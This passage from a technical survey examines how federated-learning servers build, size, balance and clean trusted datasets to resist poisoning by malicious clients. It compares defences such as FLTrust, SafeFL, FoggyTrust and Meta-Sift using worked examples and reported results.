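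Clients cannot poison data that the developer collected before they joined, but earlier contributors could have poisoned it. The Quick, Draw! sketches, for example, came from anonymous players of a public game.

### Synthetic data made without the clients

A server can also generate its examples, most simply by writing a program that draws them. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* did this for EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits in 45 classes. The server rendered each character in a cursive font at five angles and four sizes, for 20 images per class and 900 in total. The images were a crude imitation of EMNIST. Many EMNIST classes mix capital and small letters, but the server drew only one of the two.

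In each round, the server sampled 20 clients and did the following:

1. It scored each update with a formula like that of Zeno++ and dropped the half with the lowest scores.
2. It combined the rest using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and limited the length of the result.
3. It trained the resulting model on its own 900 images, with a weight that controls how strongly they count.

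If 12 of the 20 sampled clients are malicious, a perfect filter leaves eight honest clients and two malicious ones, so the median works again. The table gives the final accuracy for the letters and for the test with public photographs, with the weight in step 3 set to 0.1. Half of the malicious clients reversed their updates and the other half shifted their labels by one class.

| Clients' data | Malicious clients | Steps 2 only, no server data | Steps 1 and 2 | All three steps |
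|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and digits | None | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| Letters and digits | 30% | 83% | 71% | 85% |
| Letters and digits | 60% | 4% | 2% | 75% |
| Photographs | None | 74% | 72% | 72% |
| Photographs | 30% | 66% | 57% | 70% |
| Photographs | 60% | 9% | 10% | 53% |

With the best weight, the results against 60% malicious clients rose to 80% and 54%. Training on the server's images alone gave at most about 22% on either task. Even rough data can therefore be very useful if the server combines it with the clients' updates. Filtering alone made the results worse when 30% of clients were malicious, because it discarded many honest updates that the median could have used.

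The attacks were crude, and the tests included no backdoors. The accuracies are averages over all classes, so they do not show how well the model recognised frogs, which the server had no pictures of.

Relying too heavily on synthetic data can also ruin training even without an attack. In another version of the letter test, the filter in step 1 accepted only updates within 90 degrees of the direction that lowers the loss on the server's images. When the server gave its own images ten times as much weight as in the table, accuracy without malicious clients fell to 61%. The model had converged to a point where it fitted the font well, and from then on the filter rejected the sampled clients' updates. Dropping a fixed share of the updates instead avoided this, because some were always accepted.

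Nobody can draw a loan application in a font. For tables of records, *GuardFed* (2025) proposes a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that treats the distribution of each column separately from the way the columns vary together. To generate a record with columns *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the server draws correlated values *z*₁, *z*₂, … from a normal distribution and converts each one to the scale of its column:

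$$x_j = F_j^{-1}(\Phi(z_j))$$

Here Φ turns a normal value into a percentile, and the inverse of the column's distribution *F*ⱼ turns the percentile into an income, an age or a debt. If incomes and debts rise together in the real records, they also do so in the synthetic ones. GuardFed's server uses the synthetic records to score each client's honesty, based on how far the client's model deviates and how fairly the model treats different groups.

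A copula can turn a few trusted records into many, but it needs those real records to estimate the distributions and correlations, and any poison in them will affect the synthetic records. It also captures only how pairs of columns vary together. If default is likely only for borrowers who are young, indebted and self-employed all at once, the synthetic records may miss the pattern, and honest updates that reflect it may look suspicious to the server.

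A server without good photographs can likewise use generated ones, as *DART* (2025) suggests. *DART* trains models at the server to cope with noisy or blurred images, and it tests the use of generated images on CIFAR-10 with BigGAN, an image generator. The method is meant to withstand corrupted images at the time of use, not malicious clients, so the test shows only that generated images can replace real ones during training at the server. A defense against poisoning would also depend on who trained the generator and on what data. A generator trained on the same photographs that the clients hold would make any test of the defense too easy, and one trained on web images could have been poisoned by them.

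### Synthetic data made from what clients send

Some methods generate the server's data from the clients' contributions. This data should closely match the clients' data, but malicious clients can influence it.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* does this to detect malicious clients. The method, SafeFL, extracts examples from the path that the shared model takes early in training. It relies on the fact that training data determine how a model changes, so a server that knows how the model changed can search for data that would have caused the same change. It works as follows:

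1. In each of the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server sorts the clients' models into clusters of similar ones. It averages the largest cluster and stores the resulting shared model.
2. It creates 100 arbitrary examples and picks two stored models that are 15 rounds apart. It trains the earlier model on the 100 examples for 15 steps and measures how far the result is from the later model.
3. It changes the examples' pixels and labels slightly to reduce this distance, and repeats steps 2 and 3 with other pairs of models, 5,000 to 10,000 times in total.
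4. In every later round, it computes the loss of each client's model on the finished examples. It excludes the models whose losses do not fit in with the rest.

In symbols, the server looks for inputs *X* and labels *Y* that minimise

$$\lVert \hat{w}(X, Y) - w^{s+15} \rVert^2$$

where *ŵ*(*X*, *Y*) is the model it gets by starting from the stored model *w*ˢ of round *s* and training on the synthetic examples.

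In a simple case, a model has one parameter *w* and a loss of ½(*w* − *x*)² on an example *x*, and each training step moves *w* halfway to *x*. If the stored models show that *w* went from 0 to 3 in two steps, the synthetic example must be 4, because training on 4 moves *w* from 0 to 2 and then to 3. A client model with *w* near 4 will have a low loss on this example.

Dou and colleagues tested two versions, which differ in how they judge the losses. The better one clusters the losses and keeps the largest cluster. On CIFAR-10, with 30 of 100 clients malicious, it classified all clients correctly under the Trim attack, and 95% of them under an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. The final model reached 81% accuracy under the Trim attack, compared with 74% for FLTrust. Against a backdoor whose trigger the attackers split into four parts, the attack success rate was 5%, compared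 with 35% for FLTrust.

The published rule for the other version cannot have produced the figures that Dou and colleagues report. It excludes every client whose loss is above the median, which means half of them. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, it must exclude at least 20 honest ones, so at most 80% of its decisions can be right, but the paper reports between 89% and 95% on CIFAR-10. Without any attack, the rule would wrongly exclude about half the clients, but the paper reports 94%. These discrepancies are a reason to be cautious about the paper's other results as well.

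SafeFL's detection accuracy also depends on choices a server would have to make in advance. Using a different clustering method in step 1 lowered the better version's detection accuracy under the Trim attack from 100% to 79%. Under a mixture of the Trim attack and the split backdoor, detection accuracy rose from 72% with 10 synthetic examples to 98% with 150.

### Can such data be trusted?

SafeFL relies on an honest majority both when it averages the largest cluster of models and when it keeps the largest cluster of losses. In the one-parameter example, suppose most clients are malicious and pull the model from 0 to −3. The synthetic example is then −4. An honest model at 4 has a loss of 32 on it, while a malicious model at −4 has a loss of zero, so the server excludes the honest clients. Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL with at most 40% malicious clients and consider higher shares impractical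 for an attacker.

A better algorithm could not remove this limit, because when half the clients are malicious, a server cannot tell which half is honest from their updates alone. This remains true if the server generates examples from the updates and then scores the updates on those examples. Synthetic data generated from client updates can therefore help a server make better use of an honest majority, but it cannot replace a trusted dataset when there is no honest majority.

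Even with an honest majority, a backdoor might get through in the early rounds, when SafeFL's only defense is the first clustering. The stored models would then contain the backdoor, and the server could not rely on examples fitted to those models to expose it.

The examples are also hard to keep secret. The server sends each shared model to the clients, so a malicious client that takes part in every early round has the whole path and can run the same procedure. The procedure involves random choices, so the client's examples would not be identical to the server's, but they might be close enough to use in designing its updates.

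The privacy objection also applies to SafeFL. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that storing many shared models may expose information about clients' data. Examples that a server reconstructs from clients' training are also arguably closer to client data than text typed by Google's employees. Clients could add noise to their models before sending them, but a noise level of 2 reduced FedAvg's accuracy without an attack from 85% to 70%.

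*Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a method that does more to protect privacy. All clients use the same fixed encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers. Each client sends only summary statistics of these lists for each class, a few kilobytes in all, through secure aggregation. The server adds noise to the totals, draws new lists from the distributions that the noisy totals describe, and decodes these lists into images.

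The method is not meant as a defence against poisoning, and a server should not use its output as trusted data without further checks. A malicious client can send false statistics, for example by reporting the statistics of its images of 7s under the label 1. Secure aggregation prevents the server from finding out which client sent them.

A shared generator would be most tempting for medical images, because real scans are hard to get. *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) studies clients that train such a generator together while a server averages their versions. Malicious clients can plant a backdoor in the shared generator through this average. The proposed defence flags outliers and counts how often it flags each client. Like other outlier detection, it needs most clients to be honest, so a server that cannot assume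 this should use only generators that its clients did not help train.

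## Choosing the size and mix of the trusted dataset

A trusted dataset with too few examples makes the reference update noisy, and one with the wrong mix of examples biases it. In tests of FLTrust, the mix mattered much more than the size.

### How many examples are enough

Cao and colleagues varied the size of FLTrust's trusted dataset from 50 to 500 examples, which they drew at random from MNIST. The clients held differing data, and 20% of them were malicious. Using more than the 100 examples in the main tests lowered the error under attack only slightly.

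The batch size may be part of the reason, because the server computes each reference update from a random batch of 32 trusted examples, however many it holds. Increasing the dataset from 100 examples to 500 adds variety over the course of training, but it doesn't make any single reference update less noisy. A server that used all 500 examples in every round might gain more.

More examples help even less if they are the wrong kind. Suppose the server computes a gradient ∇f₀ from *N* trusted examples, and the true gradient over the honest clients' data is ∇f. The expected squared error has two parts:

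$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f_0 - \nabla f \rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + B^2$$

With *n* trusted examples, the server's expected squared error is σ²*d*/*n* + *B*². The first term is sampling noise, where *d* is the number of parameters and σ is the noise in each parameter from a single example. The second term comes from the mismatch between the trusted examples and the clients' data, and *B* is the error that would remain if the server had unlimited examples of the same kind. If σ²*d* is 10,000 and *B*² is 100, the total is 200 with 100 examples, 120 with 500 and 101 with 10,000. Only a different mix of examples can bring it below 100.

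The convergence proof by Shestakov and colleagues requires the trusted gradient's error to be smaller in magnitude than the true gradient, apart from a fixed allowance. Otherwise the trusted gradient could point away from the true one, and the server would favour the wrong updates.

### How a biased dataset helps an attacker

In the worked example of FLTrust, clients A and B were honest, C and D were malicious, and the reference update was (3, 4). Suppose the first parameter matters mainly for recognising the digit 1 and the second for the other digits. If nearly all the trusted images show 1s, the reference update might be (5, 0) instead:

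| Client | Update sent | Trust score, reference (3, 4) | Share of weight | Trust score, reference (5, 0) | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 41% | 0.80 | 44% |
| B (honest) | (0, 10) | 0.80 | 34% | 0 | 0% |
| C (malicious) | (−30, −40) | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| D (malicious) | (50, 0) | 0.60 | 25% | 1.00 | 56% |

Client B loses all its weight because its update is now perpendicular to the reference update. Client D, which has not changed its attack, gets the highest possible score and more than half of the weight. The combined update changes from (2.90, 2.92) to (4.56, 1.33), so the model learns much less about the other digits.

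Without the malicious clients C and D, the same bias would do little harm. Client A would get all the weight, and the combined update would be (4, 3), which is 16 degrees from the unbiased reference update, compared with 37 degrees when C and D are present. The weights depend only on relative scores, so honest clients with low scores still determine the combined update if no other client scores higher. A biased trusted dataset can therefore go unnoticed until an attack begins.

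### Tests with too many examples of one class

Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a chosen share of the 100 trusted examples, the bias probability, from one class and the rest evenly from the others. A balanced dataset has a bias probability of 0.1 if there are ten classes, 0.125 for the eight tissue types and 0.17 for the six activities. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the error rate without an attack and the second is the error rate under the attack designed for FLTrust:

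| Dataset | Balanced | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar client data | 4% / 4% | 4% / 8% | 5% / 12% | 5% / 90% | 34% / 90% |
| MNIST, differing client data | 5% / 6% | 6% / 8% | 8% / 13% | 11% / 90% | 80% / 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11% / 14% | 12% / 16% | 15% / 90% | 16% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18% / 20% | 18% / 27% | 21% / 68% | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| Human activity | 4% / 5% | 6% / 6% | 6% / 9% | 7% / 48% | 48% / 48% |
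| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | 10% / 13% | 11% / 14% | 13% / 89% | 13% / 89% | 89% / 89% |

FLTrust tolerates a moderate bias in the trusted dataset. At a bias probability of 0.2, no error rate rose by more than one percentage point under any attack, and at 0.4 the largest rise was seven points. At 0.6, at least one attack broke the defence on four of the six datasets, and at 0.8 this happened on all six.

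Accuracy without an attack rarely reveals that the trusted dataset is too unbalanced. On MNIST with similar client data, the error at 0.8 is 5%, which looks normal, but the attack raises it to 90%, the rate for random guessing. On four of the other datasets, the error without an attack at 0.8 is at most six percentage points higher than with balanced data. A routine accuracy check would have revealed the problem only on CIFAR-10.

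The attack designed for FLTrust was not always the most damaging. On MNIST with similar client data and a bias probability of 0.6, it raised the error to 12%, whereas the Krum attack, which targets a different rule, raised it to 89%. The server's operator should therefore test a biased dataset against several attacks.

The Scaling attack, the only backdoor in these tests, had a success rate of at most 6% for bias probabilities up to 0.8. This is reassuring only for backdoors that depend on enlarged updates.

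The small batches probably make the bias worse. At 0.8, a dataset of 100 examples from ten classes has only about two examples of each class other than the favoured one. Each of those classes is then missing from about half of the batches of 32, compared with about one in 50 when the dataset is balanced. If an honest client's data come mostly from such a class, then in many rounds the reference update includes no training on that class for the client's update to match.

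*XFED* repeated the test on Purchase, a dataset of customers' shopping records with 100 classes. One fifth of the clients used the paper's own attack:

| Bias probability | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy lost to the attack (points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.9% | 8.8 | 65.1% |
| 0.3 | 71.5% | 10.0 | 61.6% |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 10.3 | 58.3% |
| 0.7 | 61.9% | 14.8 | 47.1% |
| 0.9 | 60.2% | 17.1 | 43.1% |

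Here, accuracy without an attack falls by nearly 14 points, so the bias would be easier to notice than on MNIST. The damage under attack also grows gradually, perhaps because the attack is weaker. Its clients do not coordinate, and they do not know which defence the server uses.

The first row is also unbalanced, although the paper describes it as a balanced baseline. With 100 classes, a balanced dataset would have a bias probability of 0.01. At 0.1, ten of the 100 trusted examples come from one class and the other 90 have to cover 99 classes, so at least nine classes are missing. At 0.9, at least 89 are missing. The model still reaches 60% accuracy without an attack, which shows how much it can learn from honest clients whose data the server has never seen.

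*XFED* recommends FLTrust for servers that can collect a small trusted dataset, but warns that the defence is highly sensitive to the mix of classes in that dataset.

### Mismatches that these tests leave out

Having too many examples of one class is the easiest mismatch to correct. The server knows the labels of its own examples, so it can draw each batch evenly from the classes. Even the dataset with a bias probability of 0.8 has about two examples of each of the other classes, which the server could sample more often.

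The trusted dataset can also differ from the clients' data in ways that the labels don't show. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the trusted examples came from the same pool as the clients' data, so the images within each class looked like the clients' own. Even the activity test, which used data from 30 real people, drew its trusted examples from their combined data. None of the tests left a whole group of people, a language or a type of device out of the trusted dataset.

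A gap between the trusted data and users' data can make honest updates point against the reference update. After the words "chips and", a keyboard user in Texas may type "salsa" and one in Manchester "gravy". If Texans typed all the trusted examples, the reference update will make "salsa" more likely and "gravy" less likely, while the Manchester user's honest update will do the opposite. Adding more Texan examples would make the reference update more consistent without correcting this bias.

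A trusted dataset that matches the clients' data at first can also stop matching it later. Clients buy phones with different cameras, pick up new words or change their spending in a recession, while the trusted examples stay the same. Neither Cao and colleagues nor *XFED* tested this, because their clients' data stayed fixed throughout training.

### Choosing and refreshing the examples

The server's operator can start by listing the classes and the client groups the model has to serve, such as languages, regions, device types or hospitals, and setting a minimum number of examples for each. Random sampling does not guarantee these minimums. A group that makes up 1% of the clients' data will be missing from 37% of random samples of 100 examples, and a sample needs about 300 examples to have a 95% chance of including it.

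The list also shows when 100 examples are too few. Ten classes, four languages and three device types make 120 combinations. If collecting an example of each combination is impractical, the trusted dataset can at least cover every class, every language and every device type.

Setting a minimum number of examples per group gives small groups more than their share of the dataset. The server can correct this by weighting the examples so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the clients. FLTrust gives clients no extra weight for having more data, so the target is the average of the clients' individual mixes rather than the mix of their pooled examples. The server should also make sure that its batches include every group over a few rounds.

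To find out what the clients' mix is, the server can ask each client for the share of its data in each class and combine the answers with secure aggregation and added noise. A convenient measure of the mismatch is the share of trusted examples that would have to change class for the two mixes to agree:

$$\text{mismatch} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Here *pₖ* is the share of class *k* among the clients and *qₖ* is its share in the trusted dataset. In the tests with ten balanced classes, bias probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to mismatches of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. FLTrust's results suggest aiming for a mismatch of 0.1 or less, though the safe level may differ for other tasks.

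Malicious clients can lie about how much of their data belongs to each class. If 20% of clients are malicious and a class makes up 10% of the honest clients' data, the average reported share for that class can be anywhere from 8% to 28%. This assumes that the server can check that each client's shares add up to 100%, which secure aggregation makes harder. If most clients are malicious, the reports are nearly useless. In general, the reports are best used to find possible gaps in the trusted dataset for a person to investigate, because attackers could control part of the mix if the server adjusted it automatically.

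The reports also cover only what clients can count, such as classes or device types. To detect other gaps, the server's operator can include a few clients it knows to be honest, such as company phones lent to people in each region or a hospital whose staff it works with closely. If those in one region regularly get trust scores near zero while the others score around 0.4, the trusted dataset probably lacks examples from that region. The operator should compare averages over many rounds because single-round scores are noisy. This check can reveal a biased dataset before an attack does, whereas an accuracy check often cannot.

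The same clients can help the server notice when its dataset is out of date. The server can also collect a few new examples at regular intervals and compute one reference update from them and another from an equal number of old examples. If these two updates agree much less than two reference updates computed from separate halves of the old data, the clients' data have probably changed. The server can then check the new examples for poison and use them to replace the oldest examples in each group.

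Experiments directly support only one of these steps, matching the mix of classes. *FoggyTrust*, discussed below, offers some indirect support for covering groups. Using reported statistics, monitoring known honest clients and refreshing the dataset are reasonable precautions, but the tests of FLTrust and its successors did not include them.

### Combining trust scores with clustering

Some methods are designed to depend less on the mix of the trusted dataset. FLEST, a method from 2023, scores each update with a weighted average of FLTrust's trust score and a confidence score based on the other clients' updates. To compute the confidence score, the server sorts the updates into clusters, treats the largest cluster as honest, and measures how closely each update agrees with that cluster's average. If most trust scores are low, the server treats its trusted dataset as biased and gives the confidence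 scores more weight.

This works well when most clients are honest. On MNIST with data that differed across clients, FLEST's accuracy under the Trim attack was 95% with balanced trusted data and 94% with a bias probability of 0.8. Without an attack, its accuracy stayed close to FedAvg's even when all trusted examples came from one class. Such a dataset contributes almost nothing, so FLEST relied on the clients alone, as an outlier rule does.

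Low trust scores can also mean that most clients are malicious. Suppose 80 of 100 clients send the same harmful update and get trust scores of zero. FLEST sets its reliance on the trust scores by averaging the middle half of them, which are all zero here. It would therefore ignore its trusted data and follow the largest cluster, which is the malicious one. Because the method assumes fewer than half the clients are malicious, it gives up the main advantage of trusted data, which is protection when most clients are malicious.

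Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, take a different approach. Instead of dropping updates that disagree with the reference update, their rule bends them towards it. In its basic form, the rule replaces an update *g* of the same length as the reference update *r* by

$$(1-\lambda)\,g + \lambda r, \qquad \lambda = c\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

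where θ is the angle between them and *c* is a setting between 0 and 1.

This keeps honest clients from losing all their influence, but it does not correct a biased reference. In the worked example with the reference update (5, 0), suppose the server first rescales all updates to length 5 and sets *c* to 0.5. Client B's update becomes (2.5, 2.5), so it now counts, but client C's becomes (3.4, −0.8) and counts too. The average of all four is (3.75, 1.10), which points in almost exactly the same direction as FLTrust's result.

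### A separate trusted dataset for each group

If clients fall into distinct groups, the server can give each group its own trusted dataset. *FoggyTrust* runs FLTrust separately within each group and then combines the groups' results without further trust scores. The tests on CIFAR-10 used ten groups of ten clients, with half of each client's images coming from its group's main class. Each group's trusted dataset had the same mix as its clients. The table gives accuracy, with a range for three versions that combine the groups in different ways:

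| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 53.8–55.0% |
| Label flipping | 52.8% | 50.0–51.7% |
| Krum attack | 32.1% | 48.4–49.6% |
| Trim attack | 32.6% | 46.7–52.3% |
| Scaling attack | 50.4% | 51.7–55.6% |

FoggyTrust's gains under the Krum and Trim attacks are large, but it had ten times as much trusted data as FLTrust, with 100 examples per group against 100 in total. When the researchers divided 100 examples among the ten groups on MNIST, accuracy without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%, well below the 95.2% of ordinary FLTrust. They attribute the drop to slower convergence. Ten examples per group therefore seem too few, and the amount of trusted data needed grows with the number of groups.

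FLTrust also did much worse here than in the original tests, where it reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. The researchers could not reproduce that figure and suspect an undisclosed difference in the model's starting point or in how Cao and colleagues prepared the images. The size of FoggyTrust's advantage may depend on this weaker baseline.

Under label flipping, all three versions did slightly worse than FLTrust on CIFAR-10, and so did the one version tested on Fashion-MNIST. The paper attributes this to each group having only ten clients, which lets a few malicious ones with high scores do more harm. An attacker who could choose its clients' groups could do even better by filling two of the ten groups with twenty malicious clients. No honest client in those groups would compete with them for weight, and a plain average of the ten group results would give the attacker's two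 a fifth of the total weight. The server therefore needs to assign groups using information that clients cannot fake.

The most realistic test used wildlife photographs from three African reserves (a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland), with ten clients in each. Under the Trim attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.0%, while FoggyTrust's fell only from 64.6% to 60.3%. However, undefended FedAvg did better than both, with and without an attack. Photographs from the same reserve still differed in weather, light and camera position, so even a local trusted dataset may have matched its clients poorly. Training lasted only 200 rounds, so the test does not show which method would do best with longer training.

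### How much mismatch a server can tolerate

*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* allows the server's data to differ from the clients' data and limits how much the server relies on its own. The server held crude images of letters and digits in one test and photographs without frogs in the other.

The paper argues that a mismatched trusted dataset can help as long as it differs from the clients' combined data by less than the clients' data differ from one another. This is a useful way to think about the problem, but the experiments do not test it directly. They use one mismatched dataset per task and do not vary the degree of mismatch, so they do not show how much mismatch is safe.

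They do vary how much weight the server gives to training on its own data. The table shows the final accuracy with the filter that drops the worst-scoring half of the updates:

| Weight on server's data | Letters, 60% malicious | Photographs, 60% malicious | Photographs, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21% | 54% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 53% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 43% | 71% |
| 1 | 80% | 39% | 70% |
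| 2 | 79% | 40% | 68% |

When the weight was raised from 0.05 to 0.2, the letter classifier was rescued but the photograph classifier lost about 11 points. The photograph results varied a lot between runs, but the decline continued at higher weights. Without an attack, the letter classifier lost less than half a point over the whole range of weights, while the photograph classifier lost nearly four. This suggests that the photographs were the worse match, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

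The paper's conclusion that tuning the weight need not be difficult holds when few clients are malicious, but not when most are. With 30% malicious clients, the letter classifier's accuracy stayed between 84% and 85% at every weight in the table. With 60%, a weight of 0.05 was the best choice for one task and disastrous for the other, and measuring accuracy without an attack would not have shown the difference.

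The results also depend on how much the clients' data differ. The figures above come from clients whose data were moderately uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. With 60% malicious clients and a weight of 0.1, accuracy on photographs fell from 53% to 45% when the parameter was lowered to 0.1, which concentrated each client's data in fewer classes. On letters it rose from 75% to 77%. None of the attackers adapted to the defence, so a server with similarly mismatched data could do worse against attackers that did.

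## Checking that the trusted dataset is clean

A trusted dataset can match the clients' data perfectly and still mislead the server if some of its examples are poisoned. The share that is free of poison is the dataset's purity. If a fraction *p* of a source is poisoned and the server draws *N* examples from it at random, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*N*:

| Poison in the source | 50 examples | 100 examples | 500 examples |
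|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

To have a 95% chance of drawing 100 clean examples, the server needs a source in which no more than about one example in 2,000 is poisoned. A larger dataset gives a less noisy reference update but is more likely to contain a poisoned example.

### How much harm a few bad examples do

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) added poisoned examples to the trusted datasets of five defences. These defences protect models trained in one place on data the defender can see, and none is a federated aggregation rule.

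| Defence and its task | Measure | Clean trusted dataset | Bad examples added | Result | Without the defence, or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: find poisoned images | Share found | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD: recognise models with backdoors | AUC | 99.9% | 10 of 1,000 | 62.8% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | Attack success rate | 18.8% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.7% | 97.4% |
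| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | Attack success rate | 12.6% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net: train despite wrong labels | Accuracy | 91.2% | 20 of 100 | 81.8% | 70.0% |

(AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one.)

I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both put a trigger on some of the trusted images, keep the correct labels, and train the model on them to remove the backdoor. A poisoned trusted image carries the trigger with the attacker's label, so training on it restores the backdoor. I-BAU puts the trigger on fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, and Zeng and colleagues think this is why fewer poisoned images are enough to defeat it.

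According to the paper's abstract, less than 1% poison is dangerous for all five defences, but in this table only I-BAU failed below 1%. MW-Net lost nine points of accuracy when a fifth of its trusted examples had wrong labels, but it was still much better than no defence. The frequency detector's result also seems to depend on which poisoned example gets into the trusted dataset. It still found 45% of the poisoned images when Zeng and colleagues drew its 100 trusted images at random from data with 5% poison, which would include about five poisoned images.

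Some defences limit how much a single bad trusted example can affect the result. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) detects inputs that activate a backdoor in a finished model. The method makes many small changes to the model's parameters and checks whether the loss on the input rises and falls together with the losses on trusted examples. By default, the score is the average correlation between the input's loss and each trusted example's loss. No correlation can exceed 1, so one bad example in 100 can add at most 0.01 to the average.

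### Poisoned examples in a federated defence

FLTrust and Zeno also average over their trusted examples, but they average gradients and losses, which have no such limit. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if its trusted dataset is poisoned, and mention insiders and data from the internet as possible causes. They did not test this, and Xie and colleagues did not test it for Zeno.

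Xiao and colleagues tested their rule, which bends updates towards the reference update, in federated learning. They corrupted up to 10% of the 3,000 trusted images. Accuracy fell as the corrupted share grew, but with 5% of the images corrupted, their rule was about as accurate as FLTrust was with none corrupted.

This result provides little evidence about deliberate poisoning, because the corruption was random noise. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas an attacker's examples can all push in the same direction. It is also unclear what the paper means by a corrupted image, since it defines its noise attack as multiplying a client's update by a random number. The comparison with FLTrust is doubtful too, because the paper's formula for FLTrust replaces each client's update with a multiple of the reference update, which FLTrust does not do.

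A single poisoned example in the trusted dataset could matter. Late in training, the model already fits the clean examples, so their gradients are small, but it doesn't fit the poisoned example, so that gradient is large. Suppose a batch has 31 clean examples, which on their own would give the update (1, 0), and one poisoned example, which would give (0, 50). The average is (0.97, 1.56). Under FLTrust, an honest update in the direction (1, 0) now gets a trust score of 0.53 instead of 1, and a malicious one in the direction (0, 1) gets 0.85 instead of 0. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, their share of the total weight rises from 0 to 29%. With 100 trusted examples and batches of 32, the poisoned example is in the batch in about one round in three.

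FLTrust uses the reference update only to score clients, so a poisoned trusted example cannot plant a backdoor unless some clients send updates in the same direction. A server that also trains the shared model on its own data lacks this protection.

Zeno is vulnerable in a similar way. With four trusted images per round, a poisoned one has a quarter of the weight in the average trusted loss. Suppose a malicious update lowers the loss on that image by 2 and raises it on each of the other three by 0.1. The average loss then falls by 0.43. An honest update that lowers the loss on each of the three clean images by 0.1 reduces the average by only 0.08, so the malicious update ranks higher. If 1% of the source is poisoned, about one round in 25 includes a poisoned image.

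The server could limit the damage by capping the length of each trusted example's gradient before averaging. In the FLTrust example, a cap of 5 reduces the malicious clients' share from 29% to 4%. However, unusual clean examples also have long gradients, so a cap reduces the influence of rare cases that the server may have included on purpose. None of the FLTrust or Zeno experiments described here used a cap of this kind.

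### What human inspectors miss

The obvious way to check a dataset is to have people look at it. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 100 images poisoned by a different attack. Each inspector judged whether the images in one set were clean and matched their labels, with three inspectors per set.

The inspectors wrongly rejected 9% of the clean images. The share of poisoned images they missed depended on what the attacker had changed. The last column shows what this would mean for a server that has people inspect a source with 1% poison and then draws 100 of the accepted images:

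| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images missed | Chance that all 100 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8% | 91% |
| Label and image | 10 | 11% | 89% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% | at most 39% |

Without inspection, the chance is 37%. Inspection therefore helps a great deal if the attacker changes labels and hardly at all otherwise. (The last column assumes that inspectors miss the same share when poison is rarer, which may be optimistic.)

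People are good at spotting wrong labels because a cat labelled "dog" looks wrong even to someone who knows nothing about the attack. If the attacker changes only the image, the label is still correct, and the change can be small. One version of the Narcissus attack changes each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255. The inspectors did barely better than someone rejecting a tenth of the images at random, who would miss 90% of the poison. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the study does not show whether people do better with larger ones.

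### Automated filters

Zeng and colleagues also tested five existing filters that score how unusual each image is. They used each filter to select the 100 least unusual images in each CIFAR-10 class. Every filter did worse than random selection against at least one of 12 attacks.

The worst failure came from a filter that uses a model trained on the poisoned data to reconstruct a typical image of each class, then keeps the images closest to that reconstruction. Under the Narcissus attack, all 100 dog images it kept were poisoned, although only 10% of the dog images in the source were. The model had probably learned the attacker's pattern as a typical feature of dogs, which put the poisoned images closest to the reconstruction.

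For an attack that poisoned 20% of the data, the paper reports that one filter let through 7.3 times as much poison as random selection. That would be more than 100% of the images the filter chose, so at least one figure in this comparison must be wrong.

### How Meta-Sift works

Meta-Sift, a method by Zeng and colleagues, is designed to find a clean subset of a partly poisoned dataset. It splits the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Suppose ten images are labeled "dog" but one shows a cat. A model trained on the nine dog images will do badly on the cat image, while a model trained on the cat image and eight of the dog images will probably do well on the remaining dog image. The split with the highest loss on the held-out part therefore tends to separate the poisoned data from the clean data.

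In symbols, the method looks for the subset *B* that maximises

$$\sum_{z \notin B} L(\theta^*(B), z), \qquad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z)$$

where *L*(θ, *z*) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on example *z*. *B* must contain equally many examples of each class and at least half of the data overall. Without that minimum size, the method could just as well train on the poison and hold out the clean data.

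Trying every split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and learns the weights:

1. It trains an image classifier on all the data for one pass, counting every image equally.
2. It takes a trial training step on a batch of images, counting each image according to its weight. A second, small network computes this weight from the image's loss.
3. It adjusts the small network to increase the trial classifier's loss on the images with low weights.
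4. It takes the real training step with the new weights, then repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has used all the data once.
5. It repeats the whole process with different random seeds, which gives several pairs of classifier and weighting network.
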